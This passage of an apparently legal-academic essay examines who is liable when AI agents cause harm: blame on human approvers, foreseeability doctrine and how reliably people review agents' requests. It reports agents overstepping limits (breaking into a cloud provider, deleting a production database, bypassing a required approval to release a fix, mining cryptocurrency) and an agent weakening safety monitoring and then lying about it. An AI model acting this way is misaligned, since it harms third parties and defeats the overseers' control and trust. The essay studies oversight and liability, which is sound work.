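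Amazon's explanation protected a product it sells, which fits Elish's claim that a crumple zone protects the technology's reputation. The explanation is weaker evidence that an approver became a scapegoat. Amazon did not publicly name the engineer, and "misconfigured access controls" may describe a failure of the company's process as much as one person's carelessness. Amazon also changed its process in response, requiring a colleague to review access to production systems. "User error" is misleading mainly because it makes an organizational problem sound like an individual one. Amazon had set a target for 80% of its developers to use AI for coding at least once a week, and was closely tracking whether they did.

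A similar argument followed several outages on Amazon's retail site in March 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that an internal document had originally listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a trend of incidents, and that somebody deleted the reference to AI before a meeting about the incidents. Amazon said that only one incident had involved AI, and that a user's error had spread further than its systems should have allowed. Ars Technica (2026) reported that the company would also require senior engineers to approve AI-assisted changes. Their approval could be a useful check if they have time for the reviews, but otherwise the requirement mainly gives Amazon more senior people to blame.

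### When the company gets the blame

The person closest to an accident does not always get the blame. Elish herself gives a counterexample, the Therac-25, a computerized radiation machine that gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents in the 1980s. When a technician entered certain commands quickly, a software error made the machine deliver radiation while reporting that it had not. Patients and their families sued the manufacturer, and the press blamed the computer. Elish thinks the technicians escaped blame partly because they could not have seen the malfunction. The accidents also became public nearly two years after the first overdose, by which time months of investigation had traced the fault to the manufacturer.

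In *Benavides v. Tesla* (2025), a driver using Tesla's Autopilot dropped his phone and bent down to find it. His car ran through an intersection in Florida and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides and badly injuring her boyfriend. The driver admitted that he had been careless, but the plaintiffs argued that Tesla was also at fault because it let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for and encouraged them to trust it too much. A federal jury assigned 67% of the fault to the driver but still held Tesla responsible for the other 33%, and ordered the company to pay about $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages.

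Finding a human to blame is harder when nobody is in the car. In October 2023, a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, hit a pedestrian in San Francisco after another car had knocked her into its path, then dragged her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars. Regulators had to examine the company because there was no safety driver to examine first. Cruise later admitted giving federal investigators a false report and paid a $500,000 criminal fine. The fine was for the report, not the crash, so the case doesn't show that prosecutors would have charged Uber if Vasquez had not been in the car.

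### Experiments on blame

Individual accidents can't show whether people generally blame the nearest human too much. Researchers have therefore asked volunteers to judge fictional cases that differ in one detail at a time.

*In the loop, out of sync*, a 2026 conference abstract, used a fictional case in which a hospital's AI system wrongly gave a patient low priority and the patient died as a result. The first experiment divided 260 people into three groups. One group read that a nurse had to authorize each of the system's decisions, another that the nurse could intervene when necessary ("on the loop"), and the third that the nurse had no control once the system was running ("out of the loop"). Participants then rated the responsibility of the nurse, the AI system, the IT staff who designed it and the board that commissioned it.

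Ratings were almost the same whether the nurse had to approve each decision or could only intervene. Making the nurse unable to intervene changed the nurse's rating by more than 1.39 standard deviations, a very large effect, and changed the ratings for the IT staff and the board by more than 0.73. People apparently cared whether a human could step in, but not how the hospital had organized the oversight.

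A second experiment, with 520 people, also varied whether the hospital had proper control of the system. Proper control meant that the system responded to the reasons its users thought important, and that somebody involved understood its abilities and limits. This had fairly small effects on how people judged the IT staff and the board, and no significant effect on the nurse's rating. That is close to what Elish would predict, because bad design drew attention to the IT staff and the board without relieving the nurse.

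*The existence of manual mode increases human blame for AI mistakes* found that people assign more responsibility to a human who could in theory have switched to manual control, even if the human had no time or ability to do so, as in some self-driving car crashes. People also prefer a machine with a manual mode, even when it costs more and works less well. Alice's assistant broke into a cloud provider's servers at midnight to book her a class. People may blame her because she could have stayed up to answer its questions or made the booking herself, even though she had no reason to expect a break-in.

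Working with an AI can also make a person look more responsible than working with another human. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four studies in which about 1,800 people judged a harmful mistake, such as discrimination against applicants, by a pair of workers in a bank's lending team. Nothing indicated which of the two had caused it. Participants gave the human 7 to 14 more points of responsibility out of 100 when the other worker was an AI. They did this even when they imagined being the human themselves. They seemed to see the AI as less autonomous, so the effect might shrink as people get used to agents that act on their own. All four studies used the same kind of workplace, and the researchers had not registered their plans in advance.

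Other research suggests the opposite. *Who's to Blame?* (Meier, Wylie and Laham) used cases about driving, medicine and the military, and found that people blamed whichever party had broken a norm, human or machine. Driving studies have also produced conflicting results. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes one earlier experiment in which people blamed the automated member of a driving team less when both drivers made mistakes, and another in which they blamed automated drivers more than humans.

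In their own experiment, Nguyen and colleagues studied how people reassign the blame they place on an AI system when the law doesn't allow the system to be held at fault. They asked 199 American mock jurors to divide fault among the victim, the company that deployed a system, its user and the system itself. Each juror judged two cases from a set of four, which included one about lost business data. Of the 190 jurors who passed the checks on both cases, 36% gave the AI at least some of the fault in one or both. The researchers then explained that an AI system is not a legal person and asked the jurors to divide the fault again among the other three parties.

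In a case about a leaked manuscript, three jurors each initially assigned 10% of the fault to the victim, 40% to the company, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI, but they reached different final divisions. The table applies their final percentages to a $200,000 loss, assuming that the company and the user each pay only for their own share of the fault and the victim bears the rest.

| Where the AI's 15% went | Victim bears | Company pays | User pays |
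|---|---|---|---|
| All to the company | $20,000 | $110,000 | $70,000 |
| To everyone, in proportion to their existing fault | $24,000 | $94,000 | $82,000 |
| Away from the company | $50,000 | $60,000 | $90,000 |

The third juror divided up the AI's share of the fault and also reduced the company's. The company would pay $50,000 less than under the first juror's division, at the expense of the user and the victim.

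How common this "blame leakage" is depends on how it is defined. If the company should absorb all of the AI's fault, blame leaked to the user or the victim in 71 of the 97 judgments that had blamed the AI (73%). But sharing the AI's fault in proportion is also reasonable, and by that measure blame leaked in only 26 of 95 judgments (27%). Those 26 are about 7% of all the judgments in the experiment, because most jurors had not blamed the AI. The user gained blame in 16 of the 26.

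These experiments support a narrower claim than Elish's. People put a lot of blame on a human who could have intervened, even if only in theory, and evidence of bad design doesn't reliably remove that blame. But people don't always prefer to blame the human, and most mock jurors did not shift an AI's fault disproportionately onto its user. A real jury would also hear evidence for days instead of reading a paragraph.

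### A reason not to review

If reviewing an agent's work makes a person more likely to be liable, a cautious lawyer may advise against reviewing it. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's statement on AI harms creates this problem for defamation, the publication of a false statement that damages someone's reputation. Only a publisher can be liable. Mishcon de Reya explains that, under the statement, a person is a publisher if they "participated in, or authorised" the publication. They are more likely to meet this test if they manually review the AI's output before it is published.

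Suppose an agent writes 100 defamatory posts a year, and a reviewer would catch 90 of them. A company that employs the reviewer publishes ten and may be liable for all ten. A company with no reviewer publishes all 100 but has a better argument that it never participated in or authorized any particular one, so the company with the reviewer could face more liability despite causing a tenth of the harm.

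American law once had the same problem. In *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* (1995), a New York court treated an online service as the publisher of a user's post because the service moderated its message boards. A federal court had earlier protected a competitor that did not review its content. Congress responded in 1996 with section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which lets online services moderate users' posts without being treated as the publisher of those posts.

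The taskforce's test partly solves this problem, because a company is also more likely to be a publisher if it deliberately uses AI to publish statements to the public in the course of its business. A newspaper that lets an agent post articles unread so gains little by dismissing its editors. The incentive to avoid review is stronger for companies elsewhere in the supply chain, such as a platform provider that could check what its customers' agents write but has no duty to publish anything itself. The test also depends heavily on the facts, so lawyers can't be sure how much a review would matter.

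The test makes sense as a rule about responsibility. An editor who reads a false accusation and approves it knows exactly what she is publishing. But it would be a mistake to treat someone who didn't look as less responsible than someone who looked carefully and missed something. Courts could avoid this by asking whether a company should have reviewed its agent's output, and by counting careful review in the company's favor when deciding whether it was negligent. That would help less in defamation, where a publisher can be liable without being careless.

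### The Automated Vehicles Act

Britain has chosen to protect the person nearest the controls of a self-driving car. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a person in the driving seat who could take over is the "user-in-charge". While an authorized car is driving itself, prosecutors generally can't charge the user-in-charge with an offense arising from how it drives, such as speeding or running a red light. The user must still do things a computer can't, such as insuring the car.

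Responsibility for the driving moves to an "authorised self-driving entity", usually the car's manufacturer or the developer of its software. Before the government authorizes a car, it must be satisfied that the car can drive itself safely and legally. The Act aims for self-driving cars to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. If an authorized car breaks traffic rules, regulators can fine the company or suspend the authorization. The company commits a crime if it hides safety information or gives false information, and a senior manager can be guilty too. An earlier statute, from 2018, requires the car's insurer to compensate people injured when the car is driving itself, and allows the insurer to recover the money from whoever was at fault.

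The immunity has limits. A car may signal the user to take over, but it must give enough warning, and the user becomes responsible again when the warning period ends. The protection covers only authorized cars, so a driver using a system that only assists with steering stays responsible. It would not have helped Vasquez, whose car was a prototype that needed a human to watch it. The government plans to bring the full legal scheme into force in the second half of 2027.

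*Humans Outside the Loop* proposes a similar shift of liability for AI products generally, from the humans in the loop to those outside it. An equivalent law for AI agents would protect Alice and make Company Y answer for its assistant. But the Act can excuse the user because an official body has first checked the car and identified a company to take the user's place. Driving also has detailed rules that a machine can be tested against. No regulator certifies AI agents, and their work differs from one company to the next. If a legislature gave approvers immunity without setting test standards, requiring official checks and identifying a company to answer instead, it would remove a responsible person without replacing them.

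The rule on warnings would be easier to copy. Under a similar rule, an agent's request for approval would make the approver responsible only if the request left enough time to consider it.

### What the approver did choose

A defender of sign-off can reply that approvers choose to let the agent act, often because it saves them work, and that they sometimes ignore warnings. Vasquez chose to look at her phone. If the engineers at AWS knew that colleagues normally reviewed such changes, they could have asked for a review even though the system didn't require one. Excusing people like them would lead later approvers to think they can safely click "yes" without reading, and would remove a check that companies and the public rely on.

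An experiment with drones gives this reply some support. Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, asked 274 people to monitor a simulated delivery drone and choose how to respond when it got into trouble. A support system left each participant with six, four, two or one of the possible actions. People with a single option felt less responsible after a crash than the others, but those with two options felt about as responsible as those with six. A company can therefore restrict an approver's choices considerably and still leave them feeling some responsibility for the outcome. People who feel responsible may also take more care, although the experiment did not establish this.

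Faas and colleagues warn that designers might satisfy a demand for human oversight with "pseudo-choices". Their participants could always reject every action, but doing so would not have saved the drone, and they did it in only 44 of about 2,800 decisions. An approver has a similar choice if they can refuse an agent in theory but would miss a usage target or annoy an executive by doing so. Outsiders will see the option to refuse and, if the research on manual modes is right, blame the approver for not using it.

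Blaming the approver does not logically excuse the company, and the jury in *Benavides* blamed both. In practice, though, blaming the approver can lead people to excuse the company. Meier and colleagues found that people who blamed one party more tended to blame the other less. This is a good reason for investigators to examine the whole system before they name anyone, though it does not justify ignoring what the approver did.

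Dana is especially exposed to blame because hers is the only name on the form that gave the agent access to her company's production systems. If she ignored a bad test result, it would be fair to blame her for that, and calling her a crumple zone would be an excuse. If she had no such warning and no real power to refuse, people noticed her because she signed, but her signature doesn't explain why the customer's data disappeared. If the company disciplined Dana and gave her replacement the same one-page form, it would have made her a scapegoat without fixing the cause of the accident.

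## What an approver must be able to foresee

An approver who is blamed for something an AI agent did will naturally reply that nobody could have foreseen it. That reply matters a great deal if an approver is like a supervisor or someone who lends a car, because both are liable only for failing to guard against a danger they should have recognized. It matters much less if a company answers for its agent as it would for an employee. Whether the reply is true depends on exactly what the approver had to foresee.

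### Some harm, a type of harm, and how it happened

A person might foresee that an action could cause some harm, what type of harm it could cause, or how that harm could happen. IMDA's working group separated these because courts treat them differently. In negligence, a defendant owes a duty of care only if some harm to the claimant was reasonably foreseeable, and is liable only for foreseeable types of harm, such as physical injury or financial loss. The way the harm happened does not usually have to be foreseeable.

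The limit on types of harm comes from a case about a fire in Sydney Harbour in 1951. The crew of the *Wagon Mound* carelessly spilled furnace oil, which spread to a wharf about 600 feet away where men were welding. The works manager stopped the welding, asked an oil company's manager whether it was safe to continue, and let the men start again. Two days after the spill, molten metal fell from the wharf and ignited cotton waste floating on debris. The oil caught fire and severely damaged the wharf.

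The trial judge found that the ship's operators could not reasonably have known that furnace oil would burn on water. Under *Re Polemis*, a 1921 English decision, they would still have been liable, because the fire was a direct result of their carelessness. The Privy Council, which then heard appeals from Australia, rejected that rule in *Overseas Tankship v. Morts Dock & Engineering Co., Ltd* (1961). It held that a careless defendant is liable only for damage of a kind that a reasonable person should have foreseen, and it warned against hindsight: "After the event even a fool is wise." The oil had also fouled the wharf's slipways, but responsibility for that damage did not make the operators responsible for the fire.

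In a second case about the same fire, decided in 1966, the owners of damaged ships won. On different evidence, the court found that the ship's engineer should have recognized a small risk of fire, which he could have avoided at no cost. Even an unlikely harm can therefore be foreseeable enough for liability if it is easy to prevent.

The rule about how harm happens comes from a 1958 accident in Edinburgh. Post Office workers went for a tea break and left an open manhole under a canvas tent, with lighted paraffin lamps around it. Two boys, aged eight and ten, went in. A lamp fell into the hole and broke, and the paraffin vapor exploded, sending up a flame about 30 feet high. The younger boy suffered severe burns. Experts agreed that nobody would have expected an explosion, and the Scottish courts rejected his claim.

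The House of Lords ruled for the boy in *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963). The workers should have foreseen that a lamp might burn a child, and the boy's injuries were burns. It was no defense that the burns were worse than anyone would have expected, or that the lamp, "a known source of danger", had behaved unpredictably.

This rule makes practical sense because the workers did not need to predict the explosion to prevent it. Somebody watching the manhole would have prevented falls, ordinary burns and the explosion. Similarly, a backup protects a customer's data whether an agent deletes it through a bug, by misreading an instruction or by doing more than it was asked.

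| What was foreseeable? | How courts use it | In *Hughes* | With a trading agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some harm | To decide whether there was a duty of care | A child could get hurt at an open manhole | The agent could cause losses |
| The type of harm | To limit what the defendant pays for | Burns | Financial loss |
| How it happened | Usually irrelevant | An explosion of paraffin vapor | Theft from other users |

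### What an enterprise should expect

Under vicarious liability, by contrast, once an employee has committed a tort, the claimant does not have to show that the employer should have foreseen anything in particular. In *Bushey*, where a drunken sailor flooded a drydock, Judge Friendly distinguished the foresight that should lead a careful person to take precautions from the foresight of a business that can expect its activities to do some harm in the long run, however careful it is. For the business to be liable, the harm only has to be characteristic of those activities.

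Suppose one agent task in 20,000 causes serious harm. A manager who approves 20 tasks a year has about a 0.1% chance that any of them will cause such harm that year. Her company, which runs 10,000 tasks a month, should expect about six cases a year, and a developer whose customers run 100 million tasks a year should expect about 5,000. The manager can honestly call the harm a freak event, while the company budgets for it and the developer sees it every day. This is a good reason to make an enterprise pay for harm that it would be unfair to blame on the person who approved the task.

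### The trading agent that steals

The example in the last column of the table comes from IMDA's group. A company deploys an agent to trade, and the agent steals from other users' accounts. One view in the group was that the company could still be liable, because it should have foreseen financial losses, such as those from bad trades, and the theft was only an unexpected way of causing them.

The argument depends on describing the harm very broadly. Bad trades mostly lose money for the company or its clients, whereas theft takes money from people who never agreed to bear that risk. A court that described the foreseeable harm as "trading losses" would reach the opposite result. The victim's identity may also matter. In *Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad* (1928), a railroad guard accidentally dislodged a passenger's package of fireworks, which fell and exploded, injuring a woman some distance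 away. New York's highest court held that the railroad owed her no duty, because nobody could have foreseen danger to someone in her position.

IMDA's group recognized that a type of harm can be hard to distinguish from a method of causing it. English judges had trouble making that distinction within a year of *Hughes*. A factory workman accidentally knocked an asbestos cement cover into a bath of molten cyanide at 800°C. Factories had used such covers for more than 20 years and nobody thought this one was dangerous, so two men went closer to see where it had gone. A minute or two later the liquid erupted and injured a man who had come to deliver a message.

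In *Doughty v Turner Manufacturing Company Ltd* (1963), the employer should have foreseen that a falling object might splash someone and burn them, but the Court of Appeal refused to treat the eruption as a big splash and rejected the claim. This is hard to reconcile with *Hughes*, since both victims were burned by something known to be hot. The best explanation is that a lamp near children was a known danger, while a cover sinking into the bath was not. By that reasoning, a company might be liable if it knew that its trading agent could get into other users' accounts, but not if it had no reason to suspect this.

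### Is unpredictability itself foreseeable?

Some members of IMDA's group suggested a simpler approach. Since everyone knows that today's agents do unexpected things, anyone who develops, deploys or uses one might be taken to have foreseen this and accepted the risk. They also noted that an agent's autonomy is partly a choice. For example, somebody decides whether to give it a tool for operating a web browser.

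If this argument were right and it were enough to know that something unexpected may happen, every harm an agent causes would be foreseeable, and foreseeability would no longer limit liability. The trial judge in *Doughty* made a similar mistake. He reasoned that because some substances were known to explode in molten cyanide, the employer had to keep out anything that might. Lord Justice Diplock replied that the whole purpose of the bath was to put things in it. The judge's rule would have turned negligence into strict liability, because the employer would have been liable for any explosion, however carefully it had checked what went in.

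IMDA's paper reaches much the same conclusion about Alice's agent. Claimants will probably still struggle to prove foreseeability unless they can point to a defined type of harm. An approver cannot guard against a risk as vague as "this agent may do something unexpected." The risk that an agent that can delete files may delete the wrong ones is specific enough, because it gives the approver a reason to check the backups and narrow the permissions.

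Rachum-Twaig (*Whose Robot Is It Anyway?*, 2020) doubts that it will always be possible to name a type of harm. If a self-driving car runs a red light for reasons nobody can explain, the resulting injuries are still foreseeable. But a general-purpose machine that learns may eventually be able to cause almost any type of harm. A personal assistant might reveal its user's medical records because it calculates that this would help, or a home-security robot might mistake a family member for a burglar and lock them in. Courts would then have to call all of these harms either foreseeable, which would make the test meaningless, or unforeseeable, which would leave the victims without a claim.

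Rachum-Twaig sees the same difficulty in deciding whether anyone was careless. Under a formula that American courts take from Judge Learned Hand, a defendant should take a precaution if it costs less than the probability of harm multiplied by the size of the loss. With an unpredictable machine, it may be impossible to estimate the probability or the loss, or to know whether any precaution would work.

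This is less of a problem when one precaution protects against many causes. If a backup costs $1,000 a year and losing the data would cost $200,000, the backup is worth buying if the chance of losing the data is above 0.5% a year. A manager can judge whether it is without knowing how an agent makes decisions, and should include the chance of loss from human error and hardware failure. Someone who uses an AI personal assistant has no equally obvious precaution against the assistant breaking into a stranger's computer.

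Where harm can't be foreseen, Rachum-Twaig would rely on fixed duties to monitor the machine, build in an emergency brake, and keep supporting and patching it. Courts would presume negligence if someone breached these duties. Otherwise, the claimant would have to prove it. An approver would at least know in advance what was expected. But most approvers can only use an emergency brake someone else built, so the duty to provide one should fall on the designer.

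### Unpredictability as a design choice

In *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, an article on American negligence law, Abungu (2026) makes the most developed argument against excusing developers. Abungu argues that agents are opaque and unpredictable because developers, seeking better performance, chose complex neural networks over simpler systems, such as decision trees, whose reasoning people can follow. On this view, developers should not be able to avoid liability by pointing to unpredictability they engineered.

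A decision tree could not do most of what people want from an agent, so the company had to choose between selling an unpredictable product and selling no agent at all. Even so, a company that profits from that choice has a weak claim to be surprised by the results.

Abungu's proposal is narrower than the argument, because it concerns only the duty of care. American states differ on whether foreseeability affects that duty. Courts in Arizona and Wisconsin leave foreseeability to later stages of the case, while New York's courts look closely at the facts before recognizing a duty. Suppose a hospital's scheduling agent wrongly moves a critical heart patient down the surgery list and the patient dies. In a state like New York, the developer could argue that nobody could have predicted this particular error, and might win before a jury heard the case. Abungu would have courts treat any personal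 injury from an agent's misuse, misalignment or malfunction as foreseeable when deciding whether the developer owed a duty. A jury would still decide whether the developer had been careless.

This avoids unlimited liability, but may not help the patient's family as much as it appears to. American courts can also reject a claim at the later stage of proximate cause, and Abungu lists an unexpected chain of events among the possible reasons. So even if the judge rejects the developer's argument about the scheduling error, the jury could still accept it. Abungu still thinks the rules on proximate cause are fair to both sides and would leave them unchanged.

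The proposal covers only developers and personal injury, so it would not help the victims in Alice's or Dana's case. Its reasoning also does not extend easily to approvers, who chose how much the agent could do without asking but did not choose the neural network. It is fair to expect approvers to foresee the types of harm that follow from the access they granted, such as lost files if they let the agent delete files, but not everything the model might be capable of.

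### What a published incident changes

What people should foresee also changes over time. After the accident in *Doughty*, experiments showed that the covers always caused an eruption when they sank into liquid above 500°C. The employer was not liable because nobody had known this, but a factory that carelessly knocked in the same kind of cover a year later would have had no such excuse. Reports of what agents have done can likewise make a risk foreseeable to the next approver. But agents behave less consistently than the covers did, so an incident shows that something can happen, not how often it will.

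IMDA's paper cites an April 2026 incident in which a coding agent deleted a company's production database despite safeguards. Data loss was already a familiar type of harm. But after this incident, anyone who gave an agent similar access also had reason to ask whether the agent could get past the safeguards, and whether the company could recover if it did.

The group heard about another agent that got past a safeguard. It had fixed a bug, and the head of engineering was supposed to approve the fix before release. He was off work in a different time zone, so the agent found a way around the approval requirement and released the fix. Nothing suggests that this did any damage, but an approver who knows about it should not assume that an agent will wait for approval just because the rules require it.

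An agent might also get past a safeguard by reading too much into its instructions. For example, it might take a routine instruction as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, then falsely deny having done so.

This case would raise a question about what an authorization covers. If a manager tells a janitor to clear a hallway, the janitor cannot reasonably take this as permission to disconnect the smoke alarm. Likewise, a person who gives an agent a routine instruction should not be treated as having approved weaker monitoring. Whether that person should have foreseen it is a separate question, and the answer is probably no if nobody had reported such behavior before. Once somebody has reported it, anyone who decides whether agents can alter the systems that monitor them should treat it as a known risk, and should not rely on an agent's own account of what it changed. Because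 weaker monitoring does not itself injure anybody, a victim would have to show that it allowed a foreseeable type of harm that the monitoring would probably have stopped.

The developer will usually know about such behavior first, because it tests its models and hears from many customers, while an approver may see only one agent at work. Once a developer has seen a behavior, it can foresee that behavior happening again, even if it cannot explain the cause. IMDA's paper suggests that model developers could tell downstream companies and users about gaps in a model's ability to follow instructions, how often it asks a human to confirm an action, and whether it tends to cheat. An approver whose job includes choosing agents should read disclosures like these. But if the developer does not share this information, a court should not judge the approver as if they had seen it.

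News reports spread this knowledge unevenly. An engineering manager who controls production systems should have heard about an agent that deleted a production database, but we can't expect that of a consumer who uses an agent to book restaurants, or even of a manager in another industry.

### What Alice and Dana should have foreseen

Dana approved an agent's access to systems that held customers' data, and the agent deleted some of it. Data loss is an obvious type of harm for an agent with that access, even without the news from April. Dana could not defend herself by saying that nobody expected routine maintenance to cause it, because she had to foresee only the type of harm, not how it would happen.

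This does not make her liable, because someone who foresees a danger and takes reasonable precautions is not careless. Dana would have a better argument that the harm was unforeseeable if the agent had slowed the customer's service by using the company's servers to mine cryptocurrency. IMDA's paper cites a March 2026 report of an agent that diverted computing power for this purpose, but a reasonable engineering manager might well have missed that report.

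Alice's case is harder because whether the harm was foreseeable depends on how specifically it is described. IMDA's group generally agreed that carelessness by anyone in the chain, including Alice, could foreseeably harm Z and its customers. It was less sure that any of them had a close enough relationship with the victims to owe them a duty. On the type of harm, the group thought it arguable that breaking into a cloud provider was an abnormal escalation for an assistant meant for everyday tasks.

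That is right about Alice. She should have foreseen a mistaken booking, an unwanted purchase or a leak of her own card details. Z's downtime and the identity theft its other customers suffered are different types of harm, and they fell on people she had no reason to think about. If a court called all of these "financial loss", it would be holding her liable for almost anything the agent did.

Company Y had warned Alice that the agent might take unexpected actions. The warning names no type of harm, so it should not count as notice of a break-in. If it did, it would count more heavily against Y than against Alice, because Y wrote it and knew far more about the agent. Y had built an agent that could operate a computer and look for another route when one was blocked. Y should therefore have foreseen that the agent might enter a system without permission, even if it could not have predicted that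 the agent would do so because a class might soon be full. To win a negligence claim, Z would also have to prove that Y owed it a duty and failed to take reasonable care in testing or restricting the agent.

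## Whether an approver can really supervise an agent

If an approver can foresee that an agent might delete the wrong files, an obvious precaution is to have a person check the agent's actions. How much that helps depends on how often people notice the bad ones. Researchers have measured this in several settings, with mostly discouraging results.

### Experiments on human review

People tend to accept a computer's suggestion and discount evidence against it, which psychologists call automation bias. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues that found one of the largest effects. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with the help of what they believed was a new AI product. Its first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave it credibility, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7%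 of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. The product was a simulation, and few hospitals would keep a real one that was wrong so often.

Not every study finds such a large effect. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that automation bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and whether the person is accountable. According to *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), many of the studies that found automation bias used online workers who had no stake in the answer. Studies of experts doing their own kind of work found much weaker evidence or none, although the radiologists are a clear exception. In a randomized trial, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, doctors with a chatbot's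 help wrote notes that were almost indistinguishable from those of doctors without it. This suggests that the doctors weren't copying the chatbot, but it doesn't show that they would have caught its mistakes.

People miss errors through lack of understanding as well as carelessness. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) had 2,784 people check figures on greenhouse gas emissions that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports. They spent an average of 55 seconds on each figure and caught 82% of spelling errors, such as confused digits, but only 31% of errors that required them to understand the rules for choosing a figure. Offering a bonus to the most accurate tenth made no difference. The bonus was only 75 pence, and the fear of losing a job is a stronger motive. But the threat of liability, like a bonus, can only make people try harder, which doesn't help them see an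 error they don't understand.

In the experiment closest to an approver's job, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026, *Looks Fine to Me*) gave 36 people six small programming tasks each. In two of the tasks, the coding agent's work had a defect that the automatic checks did not catch. Participants missed the defect in 43 of 71 cases (61%), even though the instructions had explained that passing the checks didn't guarantee correct code. In 34 of those 43 cases, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

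Programming skill helped, but experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it, though some of the extra time probably went on fixing it. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, 2026) found that developers who work with agents also treat passing tests as a guarantee that code is correct. A manager who approved defective code might truthfully say that she had checked it and felt sure. Her confidence would not be a defense, because the standard of care is objective, but it would help her that most participants in the experiment made the same kind of mistake.

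### How people approve a coding agent's requests

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported in August that users approve 97% of Claude Code's requests for permission. An earlier post, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%. Most requests are harmless, so a high approval rate does not prove that users are careless. If one request in 2,000 is harmful, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.95% of all requests.

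A better test is whether people refuse a request they should refuse. Anthropic had a research vendor pay 1,053 professional testers to use the agent in a test environment, without telling them what the study measured. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced one approval request with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests. Auto mode, in which software rather than the user reviews the agent's actions, blocked 89% of the same commands.

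Anthropic published these results to explain why it was making auto mode the default, so it had an interest in showing that humans do badly. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, and someone whose own database was at risk would probably check more carefully. That doesn't explain why the testers' performance fell during a session. Fatigue or habit may explain the decline, although the testers who got through the most requests may also have been the ones who clicked fastest.

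Manual approval also tends to decline as users gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people who had used Claude Code fewer than 50 times let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. After 750 sessions the figure was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic thinks experienced users have moved from approving each step to watching for problems. That is plausible, but users most often interrupted to supply technical information or corrections, or because the agent was slow. The interruptions are therefore weak evidence that users were stopping dangerous actions.

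Some users grant standing permissions that are broader than they look. By June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created a rule that let the agent run some commands without asking. A typical rule allows any Python program, which is practically the same as allowing any command, because a Python program can delete files or send data elsewhere. A user could approve such a rule without realizing that it lets the agent delete a database.

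### Four hundred requests a day

Suppose a company employs a reviewer to approve its agents' actions, and 400 requests arrive in an eight-hour day. Without breaks, the reviewer has 72 seconds for each. If one request in 2,000 is harmful, a harmful one arrives about once a week. Over 250 working days, the reviewer sees 100,000 requests, of which 50 are harmful. A reviewer who catches 70% of these lets 15 through.

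Seventy percent is generous compared with the results of Anthropic's test. The table applies the test's rates to the same 50 requests. Those rates may not hold for other kinds of work, but the table shows how much the outcome depends on the rate assumed.

| Who reviews the requests | Harmful requests caught | Harmful requests that pass in a year |
|---|---|---|
| The reviewer in the example | 70% | 15 |
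| Testers in Anthropic's study | 13.6% | About 43 |
| The same testers after 50 or more requests | About 5% | 47 or 48 |
| Auto mode | 89% | 5 or 6 |

Whether the 15 misses are negligent depends partly on whether a court looks at the whole year or a single request. Over the year, a reviewer who catches 70% at this speed may be better than most. But each victim sues over one request. If that request plainly showed that the agent would delete the only copy of a customer's data, the victim can argue that any reasonable person who read it would have refused.

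Courts often accept this kind of argument. The law professor Mark Grady pointed out in *Why Are People Negligent?* (1988) that people have to repeat some precautions constantly, and that courts tend to treat a lapse as negligent even though nobody can avoid every lapse. A driver who checks the mirror 10,000 times and forgets once may still be liable for the resulting crash.

That is reasonable for drivers, who can slow down when there is too much to watch. A reviewer can't slow down if the company sets the pace. A court should therefore ask what a reasonable person would have noticed in about a minute, after hundreds of similar requests. Approving an obvious deletion without reading it would be negligent, but missing a subtle error usually would not be. The 15 misses could include both kinds of mistake.

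The company is in a weaker position because it chose the workload and can predict that some harmful requests will get through, though not which ones. Suppose a second reviewer would cost $100,000 a year and catch 70% of what the first one missed, stopping another 10.5 harmful requests. Under Judge Hand's formula, the company should hire the second reviewer if the average harm per request is more than about $9,500. But two tired reviewers may miss the same requests, which would make the second one worth less.

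The company might also be negligent for not using software to catch dangerous commands. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs lost barges in a storm after their crews missed weather warnings because the tugs had no working radios. The owners were liable even though radios were not yet standard on tugs. If software really catches 89% of dangerous commands, a company that relies on a human alone may struggle to show that it took reasonable care. Adding a human to the software helped very little in Anthropic's test, where the testers refused only six of the 116 dangerous commands that auto mode had allowed.

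### Errors that nobody could have noticed

Selbst (2020), in *Negligence and AI's Human Users*, argues that negligence law depends on whether a person could have prevented the harm by taking more care. The article mainly concerns tools that advise a human, such as software that recommends a medical treatment. These tools are appealing partly because they find patterns people can't see, but a doctor who can't see the pattern may also be unable to tell a correct recommendation from a wrong one. If she can't, and she follows a wrong one, she is not at fault and the patient has no negligence claim against her. AI could therefore reduce injuries while leaving the people it does injure without compensation.

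Courts usually adapt to a new technology as they learn what careful use looks like. Selbst doubts they will do so quickly with AI, because companies keep their systems secret, the risks depend on context, and the technology changes fast. Selbst wants legislation that at least requires AI to be interpretable and transparent. Leaving these cases to product liability would be unsatisfactory, because a professional could then escape a duty of care by buying a more advanced computer.

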